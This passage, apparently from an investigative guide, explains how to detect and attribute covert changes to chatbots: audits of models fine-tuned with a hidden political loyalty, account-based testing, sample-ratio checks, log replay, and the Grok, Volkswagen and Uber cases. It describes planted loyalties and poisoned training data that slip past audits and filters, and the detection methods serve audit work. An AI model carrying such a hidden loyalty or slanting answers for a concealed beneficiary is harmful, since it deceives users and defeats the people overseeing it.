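Swapping the politician's name was a better check. Lamerton and Roger repeated the most informed audit of the middle-sized model with four other politicians. Fixed prompts produced the behaviour 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and between 4% and 8% of the time for the others. In the automated conversations, the real beneficiary also stood out on three of Petri's four scores for each transcript. A general willingness to help extremists would not explain this gap, since it should benefit all five politicians.

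Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small and that the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own test set. Some of the misses therefore came from conversations in which the loyalty did not appear. Their models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the detection rates may not apply to larger ones. They expect methods that examine a model's internal calculations to do better, but did not try any.

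The study also suggests that if only one of two accounts had such a model, comparing them on ordinary prompts would show only a small difference. On these prompts, the three main models' predictions differed from the originals' by less than 0.006 nats per token (nats are a unit of distance between probability distributions). For comparison, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time differs from a fair one by about 0.005 nats. Comparing enough ordinary answers might reveal a gap of that size, but honest further training can produce one too, so finding one would not indicate a loyalty.

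The same comparison would be easy with the right prompts. If the altered model showed the loyalty in seven of ten suitable conversations and the original in none of ten, the p-value would be about 0.003. Finding those prompts is harder. Testing 50 politicians with 20 possible conditions each, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad list, and recommend starting with the beneficiaries and conditions that a plausible threat would involve. An investigator with a complaint from one region about one candidate already has a possible beneficiary and a possible condition to test.

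## Tracing a difference to an experiment, a region or a customer

Tests on text can show that two accounts get different systems, but not why. To find out, an investigator compares many accounts whose details she knows and looks for the detail that predicts which system an account gets. If accounts in Brazil get warmer answers about a candidate than accounts elsewhere, whatever their plan, language or device, the system probably depends on the country. If the accounts that get warmer answers have nothing in common, an experiment is more likely.

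### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers developed the method on search engines. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, examines which facts about a user changed the results on Google and Bing. For each characteristic, the researchers created new accounts that were otherwise identical, plus a control that duplicated one of them. To study gender, they used a male account, a female account, one marked "other" and a second female account as the control. Each account ran the same 120 searches every day for 30 days.

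Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, and an effect of gender would have to be larger than that noise. The researchers reduced the noise by running each search on every account at the same time, from neighbouring network addresses. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because one search could affect Google's results for the next. When they searched from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii.

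Only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect, while browser, age, gender and search history had none. The researchers also compared the results of 200 real Google users and 100 real Bing users with those of new accounts. After they subtracted the noise, personalisation explained differences in 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing.

The same design works for a chatbot. The investigator turns off memory, disconnects email, starts a new conversation for each question and keeps the wording the same. She then changes one factor at a time.

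| Factor | What to change | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Nothing except the account itself | Several accounts on one device may share an identifier |
| Country | Declared location, network address and billing address, each separately | The service may use only one of them |
| Language | The language of the question, within one country | Translation can alter the question |
| Subscription | The plan, on the same account before and after an upgrade | Plans may openly include different models |
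| Organisation | A person's work account against their personal one | The employer may add its own instructions |
| Device | Phone, browser and installed program, with the same account | Older software may lack a recent change |
| Date | Nothing except the day | An update may reach every account at once |

Hannák and colleagues could treat A/B tests as noise, but an investigator who may be looking for an A/B test needs several accounts for each setting. Suppose she has one account in Brazil and one in Portugal, and the developer is testing two versions on random halves of its users. The two accounts will be in different arms half the time, and the difference in their answers will look like an effect of country. Asking 200 questions from each account doesn't help, because an account normally stays in its arm.

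With ten accounts in each of the two countries, an even random split would put about five from each country in each arm. If only the ten Brazilian accounts get warmer answers, a random split is a poor explanation, because only one of the 184,756 ways to choose ten accounts from 20 selects exactly those ten.

An investigator should start from the complainant's user account. Suppose only free accounts in Brazil get the altered version. If she starts with a paid account in Portugal and changes one factor, she will reach a paid Brazilian account or a free Portuguese one, and see nothing unusual in either. If she starts with a free Brazilian account, the difference disappears when she changes either the country or the plan, so she learns that both matter. Testing every combination instead would take 128 settings for seven factors with two options each.

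### Several kinds of location

A service can learn a user's country in several ways, and two products may not use the same one. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, put 300 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. They varied the location that the software declared separately from the location of the network, and asked everything twice, for a total of 31,200 answers. To compare two answers, they divided the number of websites that both cited by the number that either cited. The effect of location is then

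$$L = \bar{J}_{\text{same}} - \bar{J}_{\text{different}}$$

where the first term is the average overlap between identical requests and the second is the average overlap between requests from different locations. If identical requests overlap by 0.40 and requests from two countries by 0.12, for example, the effect is 0.28.

ChatGPT's answers differed when the declared country changed and the question asked for something nearby, such as a plumber. Changing the network's country had practically no effect. In a pilot, declared coordinates had no effect on Gemini, but the network's country had an effect of 0.43 on questions about something nearby and 0.23 on questions unrelated to place, such as which robot vacuum is best. An investigator would have had to change both the declared location and the network address to find the regional differences in both models.

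The recommended businesses also changed. When Chen and Koudas asked which shop has the cheapest groceries, Gemini named Aldi, Lidl and Tesco over a British connection and No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics over a Canadian one. Someone counting recommendations could easily mistake this for favouritism. The study used small models and connections through data centres, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

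The investigator also has to check which location the service has assigned to her. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in Amazon's Virginia data centre, and Google gave nine of them British results, probably because a database of network addresses was wrong.

### What each explanation predicts

In a simple randomised test, a user's assignment is independent of the user's characteristics and of everyone else's assignment, as *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains. If a difference has another cause, we would expect particular accounts to get the change, or the number of affected accounts to change over time in a particular way.

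| Explanation | Accounts that get the change | Over time | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test | A share of otherwise identical accounts | Ends, after which everyone gets the same version | Open new accounts and see whether the stated share gets it |
| Staged rollout | A random share at first | Grows to everyone, or the developer withdraws it | Ask the same accounts every week |
| Legal version | Those in one jurisdiction | Starts with the law or order and lasts as long | Ask about subjects the law doesn't regulate |
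| Customer version | Those under one contract | Starts and ends with the contract's terms | Compare one person's work and personal accounts |

A random test and a staged rollout look alike on any single day. Suppose five of 100 test accounts have a change in the first week. If the number rises to 20 and then 50, and the accounts that had the change keep it, the developer is probably rolling it out. If five accounts have it for a month and then none do, it was probably a test or a failed rollout.

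An experiment can also look like a customer version if the platform assigns whole organisations to an arm. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs accounts from several organisations with the same contract. A random test would give the changed model to only some of these organisations, while a version tied to the contract should reach all of them.

A rollout that starts in one country can likewise resemble a version made to comply with that country's law, but only the rollout should later spread to countries where the law doesn't apply. The subjects on which answers differ are an even more useful clue. For example, a law restricting what chatbots may write about court cases doesn't explain warmer answers about an airline.

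Comparisons between dates are the hardest to repeat. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion on xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 rarely took a position when the user first asked. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers had also changed. The audit concludes that the data show "Grok's behavior changed between releases, not why". By then nobody could query Grok 3 to investigate further. Investigators should therefore run comparisons while the disputed version is still in service, and save every answer with its date.

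### How many accounts to use

A small set of accounts will usually miss a variant that few people get. If the developer serves it at random to a share *p* of accounts, the probability that at least one of *n* accounts gets it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a variant is served to a random 1% of accounts, a sample of 20 accounts has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one that receives it. The investigator needs 299 accounts for a 95% chance. If she checks 20 and finds no variant, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a random variant that reaches more than about 14% of accounts.

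These figures assume that she recognises the variant whenever an account has it. If her test on text detects it only 80% of the time, she needs 373 accounts. False alarms are a bigger problem. With 299 accounts, about three have the variant, but a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% also flags about 15 of the others. She can retest the flagged accounts on new answers, which leaves about two real cases and, on average, fewer than one false alarm.

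The accounts also have to be assigned independently of each other. If the developer assigns whole organisations to test groups, 299 accounts at one company count as one. Some tests include only new customers, as Anthropic's pricing test did, and anyone checking with old accounts would never find them.

Sampling accounts at random is a poor way to find a variant aimed at particular people. If a covert change reaches 2,000 reporters in one region and the product has ten million users, an investigator would need almost 15,000 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including one of those reporters. Recruiting reporters in that region would work better.

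### Checking whether a test was really random

A developer's explanation can be precise enough for outsiders to contradict. Suppose a company says that warmer answers about a candidate came from a declared test on a random 5% of users. Investigators check the accounts of 100 journalists and find the warmer answers in 14, when they would expect about five. The probability of finding 14 or more is

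$$P(X \ge 14) = \sum_{k=14}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{100-k} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000. Either something very unlikely happened or the company did not choose these journalists at random from all its users at a rate of 5%.

Experimenters run a similar check on their own tests and call a failure a *sample ratio mismatch*. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that every test on the company's platform must pass before analysts see its results. The check compares the number of users observed in each arm, *O*, with the number expected, *E*:

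$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

In a test meant to split 100,000 users evenly, the formula gives 14.4 for arms of 50,600 and 49,400. A random split would produce a gap at least this large only about 0.015% of the time. In a test of 1,000 users, the same percentages could easily arise by chance. Microsoft counts a mismatch when the p-value is below 0.0005. The result for 14 journalists is just below that threshold, but 13 would not be enough. The formula is an approximation and works badly when the expected number is as small as five. It would overstate the evidence about the journalists more than tenfold, so the exact sum is safer.

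A test can pass this check overall and still fail it among journalists. If a million users are in the test and 50,000 are in the arm, nine extra journalists would not visibly change the total. When Microsoft's engineers diagnose a failed test, they look for mismatches within segments, such as users of one browser. An outside investigator would ask for the same breakdown by profession or region if the developer has it, or build one from the accounts she can reach.

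A mismatch does not prove that anyone targeted journalists. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes the check as a way to detect selection by a rule other than simple random sampling, but the check doesn't identify the rule. About 6% of Microsoft's tests had a mismatch, usually without any suggestion of bad faith. In one test on the news site MSN, a carousel with 16 cards instead of 12 engaged some readers so much that software misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. Developers can also cause a mismatch by expanding arms unevenly. Letting people choose their own arm can cause one too, because journalists who write about technology may be unusually quick to turn on an experimental feature.

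Another innocent explanation for the 14 accounts is that the company assigned whole newsrooms to the test instead of individuals. If the 100 journalists work in ten newsrooms of ten people each, 14 or more accounts could be affected only if the test included at least two newsrooms. The probability of that is 8.6%, which is unremarkable.

The company may also have counted users differently. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends checking the balance at three stages: when the platform allocates a user to an arm, when the user's software activates the test, and when the user does something that triggers the change. Suppose the company allocated 15% of accounts to the altered version but only a third of those users asked about politics. It could truthfully say the test affected 5% of users. Almost every political journalist asks about politics, so about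 15 of the 100 journalists would see the change. The investigator should ask for the counts at each stage and compare the journalists with other people who ask about politics as often.

Mistakes in identifying the affected accounts matter too. If the investigator uses accounts' answers to infer which ones are in the test, and her method has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, she should expect to flag nearly nine of 100 accounts even when the company's explanation is true. In that case, she would flag 14 or more about 5% of the time. Retesting the flagged accounts reduces this problem, and reliable assignment logs from the developer would avoid it.

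The balance check is also weak at detecting moderate targeting. If journalists were twice as likely as other users to get the change, there would be only a 12% chance that 14 or more of 100 journalists had it. If they were four times as likely, the chance would be 95%.

### When the ordinary version changes during a test

Comparing an account with a duplicate measures noise, but it can't reveal a change that reaches every account. A dispute over Facebook shows how such a change can affect even a large randomised study.

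*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, reported an experiment from the 2020 US election. Between 24 September and 23 December, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Many readers took this as evidence that the algorithm reduced misinformation.

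But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published by *Science*, that Meta had altered the control group's feed. Around the election, it had introduced 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, meant to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, the researchers found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November and 8 March, a period that covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

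The algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the newest-first feed's, or 59.1 if the newest-first share is set at 100. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them, and the algorithm's advantage would have been about 22%. This is a rough illustration, because the periods overlap only partly and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

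Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The original researchers stood by their conclusions, replying that their results compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm as it was at the time. This is a fair defence of the experiment, since random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but a weaker defence of using the result to describe Facebook's ordinary feed.

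The election gave Meta an obvious reason to introduce the measures, and Bagchi and colleagues did not show that it did so to improve the study's result. They did warn that a platform could change its algorithm to look better if it knew that researchers were studying it. Outsiders could not reconstruct what had happened from public information. The full list of 63 changes has not been made public, but Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* that a leaked congressional memo describes and dates 12 of them. On 30 November, for instance, Facebook stopped demoting posts that matched certain phrases about voter fraud. It started again after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

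Someone investigating a chatbot can reduce this problem by asking the same questions from several accounts every day, starting before the developer knows about the inquiry if possible. A sudden shift in the answers to every account on one date would indicate a general change. The investigator would still need the developer's dated list of changes to explain the shift, and would have no earlier answers to compare if the change was made just before the inquiry began.

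### How test accounts differ from real users

New accounts are easy to control because they have no history, but that also makes them unlike most people's accounts. When Hannák and colleagues sent real users' searches through a single network address, Google still returned results for other places, apparently because it had information about those users beyond their current address. Because their artificial accounts had no such history, the researchers reported the personalisation they found but did not claim that other kinds were absent.

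Requests through a developer interface are even less like ordinary use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that personalisation can make responses to identical prompts differ between the developer interface and real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. Investigators should therefore reproduce a finding from the developer interface in the app before using it to explain an app user's complaint.

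Auditors of social media try to make their accounts more realistic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) matched each account's language, time zone and network address to the United States. Bans and failed address checks were a serious problem early on, but with the final settings TikTok banned only one account, which was created in the US and later appeared to be abroad. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gave a language model a persona for each account, with an age, a city, an education and one of nine political types, and let the model decide how the account behaved. Such accounts have more varied histories than blank ones, although the model may still behave like a stereotype of the person described.

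Conversations donated by real users avoid this difficulty, but people who get strange answers are more likely to donate. Suppose a harmless random test affects 5% of users, and those users are three times as likely as others to donate. About 13.6% of donors will then be in the test. An investigator with conversations from 100 donors would expect about 14 of them to be in the test, the same number that earlier seemed inconsistent with the company's explanation.

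She can avoid this by drawing up the list of journalists before anyone looks at their answers, asking everybody on it and recording who refuses. Choosing people at random is not enough if many of them decline. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, the Meta project recruited nearly 200,000 people through invitations in their feeds, so even that large sample included only people who agreed to take part.

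### When a covert change follows a lawful boundary

Someone could put a covert change in a variant that already has a legitimate audience. Suppose a country's election law forbids chatbots from repeating unproven criminal allegations during a campaign, so the developer adds a filter there. Someone then makes the filter stricter for one candidate. Every account in the country gets the change, it starts with the campaign, and it affects only the subject that the law regulates. The factor-by-factor design would trace the change to the country, and the law would seem to explain it.

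The investigator can still test whether the filter does what the law requires. She can ask about equally unproven allegations against other candidates, or compare the answers with those of a rival developer that must follow the same law. If only one candidate gets the extra protection, and only in this developer's product, the law probably doesn't explain it. A faulty filter might, and so might a lawful court order that protects only that candidate and names only this developer.

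Differences in customer versions are even harder to trace, because the customer may have asked for the change and the contract may be confidential. If a company's assistant favours one supplier, employees can confirm that the assistant on their personal accounts doesn't, but they can't tell from this whether their employer openly chose the supplier, one of its managers did so secretly, or somebody at the developer added the preference, because all three would affect the same accounts. To find out, an investigator needs the variant's instructions and the records of who wrote and approved them.

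## Proving from a developer's records who changed what

Suppose an investigator has found that a chatbot gives one group of accounts more favorable answers about a bank. Asking the chatbot more questions won't show who made the change or why, because a line in a system prompt affects the answers in the same way whatever its author intended. To find out who and why, she needs to read the developer's records and talk to the people who wrote them.

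An accusation that someone secretly altered a model combines four findings, and each needs its own proof.

| Finding | Evidence that can establish it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs differ | Repeated tests on several accounts, with saved answers | Relying on two screenshots |
| A specific change caused the difference | Configuration history, hashes and a replay of the request | Blaming whatever changed most recently |
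| A specific person made or approved the change | Records of edits and approvals, sign-in logs, messages, testimony | Assuming that an account's owner was the one using it |
| The stated purpose was false | The written purpose, the measures chosen, the people affected, messages from before the complaint | Treating a harmful result as proof of intent |

An investigator can reach these findings in any order. A leaked message may reveal the purpose of a change before anyone has measured its effect. But each finding needs its own proof, and in public arguments about AI companies, people often treat proof of the first as proof of the last.

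### What each record can settle

An assignment log lists which accounts received which arm of an experiment, and when. If the platform assigns arms by hashing, the investigator can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the log. A mismatch for a particular account suggests someone overrode the random assignment or edited the log, although a change in the assignment rules could also explain it.

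The configuration history is a dated list of edits to prompts, flags and filters, ideally with the old text, the new text and the account that made each edit. It narrows the possible causes to changes that only the affected accounts received.

Hashes can show whether users got the version that people approved. A developer can record a hash of a prompt or a file of weights at approval, and the server can record another when it answers. If the hashes match, the server used the approved version. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, but hashes don't show what changed, so the developer also has to keep the versions themselves. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking the models in service against reference hashes, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. They are concerned that an attacker could swap legitimate weights for altered ones, and note that system prompts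 could be swapped in the same way.

They also recommend that several people authorise each release, and that the log document who approved it, what tests took place and how the model should behave. An investigator could then compare the intended behaviour with the actual behaviour. These are proposals, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

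Comparing an experiment's written purpose with its metrics helps show whether that purpose was the real one. A test of shorter answers should measure length. If it also counts clicks on one bank's website, the developer should explain why. A purpose the team wrote before the test is better evidence than one it wrote after a complaint, but even an honest early statement may leave out a second reason.

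Messages are often the best evidence of what people knew, because colleagues have to tell each other what they want done. But messages can also mislead, particularly when an investigator has only part of a conversation.

### Replaying a request

A replay tests whether a particular change caused an answer. The investigator takes a request from the log, rebuilds the configuration the server used at the time, and runs the request on it. She then removes only the suspected change and runs the request again. Anthropic's engineers did something similar in 2026 when they removed lines from Claude's system prompt one at a time.

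She needs more than the user's question for this, because the model's input may also have included earlier messages, stored memories or a web page that has since changed. Privacy rules may prevent her from reading other people's conversations, but the person who complained can give her permission to read his.

She should start by replaying the request many times under the full recorded configuration. If the slant never appears, the record is probably incomplete or wrong, and she will learn nothing by removing lines from it. A change can also contribute to the slant even if removing it makes no difference. If a line in the prompt and a filter both favour the bank, the slant may remain when she removes only one, so she will discover their effect only by removing both.

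Changes to a model's weights are harder to test this way. Replaying the request with the previous weights can show that the new weights caused the difference, but those weights may reflect millions of training examples. To prove that a particular set of examples was responsible, the developer might have to train the model again without them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training is not exactly repeatable, so auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play. Saving a full record of every step would also take an enormous amount of storage.

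Reading the training data may be quicker. Lamerton and Roger's audits of a model's answers mostly failed, but they found that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the examples they had planted. Other methods of planting a behaviour are harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the altered examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked. Suspicious training data can therefore support an accusation, but someone may have planted a behaviour even if the data look clean.

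### An invented case, from complaint to finding

On 2 June, a consumer group in Portugal complains that a chatbot keeps recommending one bank for mortgages. The group's volunteers ask the same question 100 times from each of 20 accounts. The chatbot names the bank first in 31 to 45 of the answers on each of nine accounts, and in 7 to 17 on each of the other 11. The developer replies that it runs tests.

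In late August the developer gives an outside auditor access to its records. The assignment log places those nine accounts in the treatment arm of an experiment on shorter answers about personal finance, and the other 11 in the control arm. If the arm had nothing to do with the bank, the chance of this match would be one in 167,960.

The configuration history contains two versions of the arm's system prompt. Reviewers approved the first on 4 May, and its only new line is an instruction to be brief. On 12 May somebody added an instruction to mention the bank's fixed-rate mortgages first, and from then on the hash the servers recorded no longer matched the approved one. The auditor replays the volunteers' question 200 times under each of three configurations.

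| Configuration | Answers that name the bank first |
|---|---|
| As recorded, with both lines | 77 (38.5%) |
| Without the line about the bank | 25 (12.5%) |
| Without the line about brevity | 74 (37%) |

Removing the line about the bank lowers the rate by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 34. Removing the line about brevity has no clear effect, so the auditor concludes that the line about the bank is the cause.

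The edit came from an engineer's account, which someone had signed into with her security key on her work laptop. A manager's account approved it four minutes later as a "wording fix". The engineer says she pasted in text the manager had sent her in the team's chat. The manager says he sent nothing and approved the edit without reading it. The company automatically deletes chat messages after 90 days, so any from 12 May disappeared on 10 August.

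The auditor can report that the line caused the difference, that the engineer added it, that the manager approved it, and that "wording fix" was an inaccurate description of it. Without the deleted messages, she can't establish who wrote the line, whether the manager knew what it was, or whether the bank had asked for it. She also can't treat the deletion as evidence against either employee, because the developer deletes everyone's messages on the same schedule. But the complaint arrived 69 days before the deletion, so the developer could have saved the messages by suspending the schedule. The bank may still have copies of any correspondence, which would help if someone can make it produce them.

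### The changes to Grok's prompt

The public received much less proof than this about the two best-known unauthorised changes to a chatbot's instructions, both made in 2025. In February, users of xAI's chatbot Grok read its system prompt, which xAI let them see, and noticed a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin added that Musk, who owns xAI, "was not involved at any point".

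The second change began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and affected the Grok account that replies to people on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the behaviour the same day.

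xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that its code review process for prompts "was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI did not disclose who had made the change.

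Outsiders could establish that Grok's answers had changed, and in February they could read the prompt line that was probably responsible. For the May answers, the evidence of the cause is mainly xAI's admission, with some support from Grok's return to mainstream sources after the company restored the prompt. Grok's replies sometimes included the claim that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. Models can generate false explanations of this kind, so the replies were a reason to check the prompt but not proof of what it contained.

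Outsiders had only xAI's word that the changes were unauthorised. If a senior person had privately told an employee to bypass review, the review system would contain the same gap as if the employee had acted alone. Sign-in logs and messages might distinguish the two cases, but xAI did not publish any. Its account may still be true, but the public had good evidence for the first two findings and almost no independent evidence for the others.

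Outsiders could check whether xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, but they could not check the extra review or the monitoring team, which were inside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a non-profit's comparison of AI companies, found that xAI was regularly releasing prompts for several Grok products. Anthropic published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the three Chinese developers in the comparison published none for their leading systems.

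Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that the server uses it. When Grok produced antisemitic answers in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. (He later thought that the refusal in his title might be a display fault.) He suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Careless manual copying could easily cause such a mismatch, but outsiders still could not treat the published history as a complete record.

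Developers can also change more than the prompt. The Decoder reported that in April, after xAI removed the February line, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or another hidden control. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect, and a replay with the earlier weights would have helped settle the question.

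Both changes were unusually easy to see. The February line was in a prompt that anyone could read, and the May change affected public replies on many subjects, so users could compare them within hours. Even this public evidence was fragile. According to The Decoder, X appears to have systematically deleted the replies afterwards.

### How Volkswagen's explanation collapsed

Two older cases outside AI show how investigators went from finding a difference to proving its purpose. Volkswagen's is the better documented because the company agreed to a detailed statement of facts when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice published the statement with the plea agreement.

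In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that researchers had tested three diesel cars on the road and found that two, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed their laboratory tests. The California Air Resources Board, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked the company to explain the difference. That October, Volkswagen employees gave false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems, and the company kept offering repairs for the supposed faults.

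The regulators could gradually build a case that Volkswagen was lying. They asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of their own. Their decisive advantage was that Volkswagen could not sell the next year's cars without their certificates, which they threatened to withhold. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting in California. The next day, an employee disobeyed it and told the regulators that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the road than in the laboratory. A supervisor formally admitted the deception on 3 September, about 17 months after the company had learned of the road tests.

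The admission established the cause, but proof of who had approved the software, and what they knew, came from inside the company. In a 2006 email, an engineer warned colleagues that a function of this kind was purely a way to beat the test and could not be used in its current form. Later that year, employees explained the software's purpose to a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and in effect told them not to get caught. Automotive Fleet quotes a message that the prosecutors' complaint attributes to Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who had just heard about the road tests: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Someone who believed the cars had a technical fault would be unlikely to write that.

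To link the company's conduct to particular people, prosecutors also needed to know who held which job at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty* lists the posts managers had held and when, including Schmidt's move in early 2015 from the American environmental office to the German headquarters, where he worked on emissions issues. In an AI company, where people change teams often, a record of approval by "the head of the product" is of little use without a dated list of who held that post.

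As Volkswagen prepared to order staff to preserve documents, a company lawyer told engineers that the order was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete it. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked another company to delete its copies. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. The deletions were themselves an offence, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* includes obstruction of justice among the company's three guilty pleas. In the invented bank case, the messages were deleted on a routine schedule, so their loss proved nothing. If someone had deleted them to get ahead of a preservation order, the deletion would have been evidence against that person.

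Volkswagen's first admission was incomplete. In March 2015, Audi employees had assured California's regulators that a larger engine did not have the same problem, and California approved the cars. On 2 November, Volkswagen still denied that the engine contained any forbidden software. On 19 November, Audi admitted to three undisclosed functions, one of which met the legal definition of a defeat device, and it made further admissions in May and July 2016. An AI developer that admits to one altered variant may also have others, so investigators should keep testing the variants it has not mentioned.

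### Uber's Greyball

Uber's case is closer to a covert variant of a chatbot, because Uber treated people differently depending on their account. It used a tool called Greyball to show a false version of its app to selected people, including officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. When an official in Portland, Oregon, tried to order rides in 2014, drivers cancelled on him, which could have happened to any customer by chance.

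The New York Times exposed Uber's Greyball tool in March 2017, after four current and former employees described it and supplied documents. Uber replied that it used the tool against people who broke its terms of service, such as those who meant to harm drivers. Greyball did have such uses, so its existence alone did not prove an improper purpose, and investigators also had to find out whose accounts Uber had marked. Portland's transport authorities opened an inquiry, and Uber acknowledged that it had used Greyball to avoid the city's officials.

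The Portland official could not have learned from his own phone that Uber had selected him. Similarly, a chatbot user who gets an unusual answer cannot tell from that answer whether the developer selected them. A list of the accounts that got the variant may be better evidence of its purpose than the code.

### When the leadership approved the change

Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Requiring two approvals is little protection if both approvers report to the person who wants the change. The hashes would match and the log would be accurate because the company had properly approved the version it served, and the wrongdoing would be in concealing the change.

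Anthropic disclosed its invisible limits on Claude Fable 5, so critics could object to them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) raises the concern that developers might move on to sabotage that is both silent and undisclosed, which would leave critics no system card to criticise.

If the people who control the records approved the change, somebody has to get evidence out without their cooperation.

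| Who | What they can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | What the person already knows or has access to | Cannot compel anyone; may face dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Can refuse to approve the company's account, but cannot force it to open its files |
| Court | Documents and sworn testimony, often from third parties as well | Needs a case; legal privilege and national borders restrict it |
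| Regulator | Whatever the law allows, which may include inspections and the power to block sales | Has to know what to ask for |
| Monitor appointed after a settlement | Continuing access to records and staff | Usually arrives after the wrongdoing has come to light |

Whistleblowers can tell investigators which records to request. A regulator that asks for "all records about bias" may get a million documents, while one that knows the date of a prompt edit can ask for that edit and the messages sent around that time. A whistleblower's account still needs checking, since an employee may misunderstand another team's change or have a grievance.

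An auditor hired by the developer depends on its cooperation, but can at least report what the developer refused to provide. Courts and regulators can also seek evidence from people and companies the developer's leadership doesn't control. A bank that benefited from a covert change may have emails about it, and a cloud provider may have its own logs. Volkswagen's employees evidently knew that outsiders could hold such evidence, because they asked the other company to delete its copies.

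The monitor in the Volkswagen settlement had broader access than most auditors. For three years, the company had to give the monitor access to all the information, documents, facilities and employees the monitor reasonably requested within the scope of the job. The monitor was not Volkswagen's lawyer, so talking to the monitor did not in itself make information privileged. If Volkswagen wanted to withhold something and the two sides could not agree, the monitor could require the company to tell the Justice Department in writing what it was withholding and on what legal basis. An AI auditor could ask for a similar term, which would require the developer to disclose that a record exists before refusing to show it.

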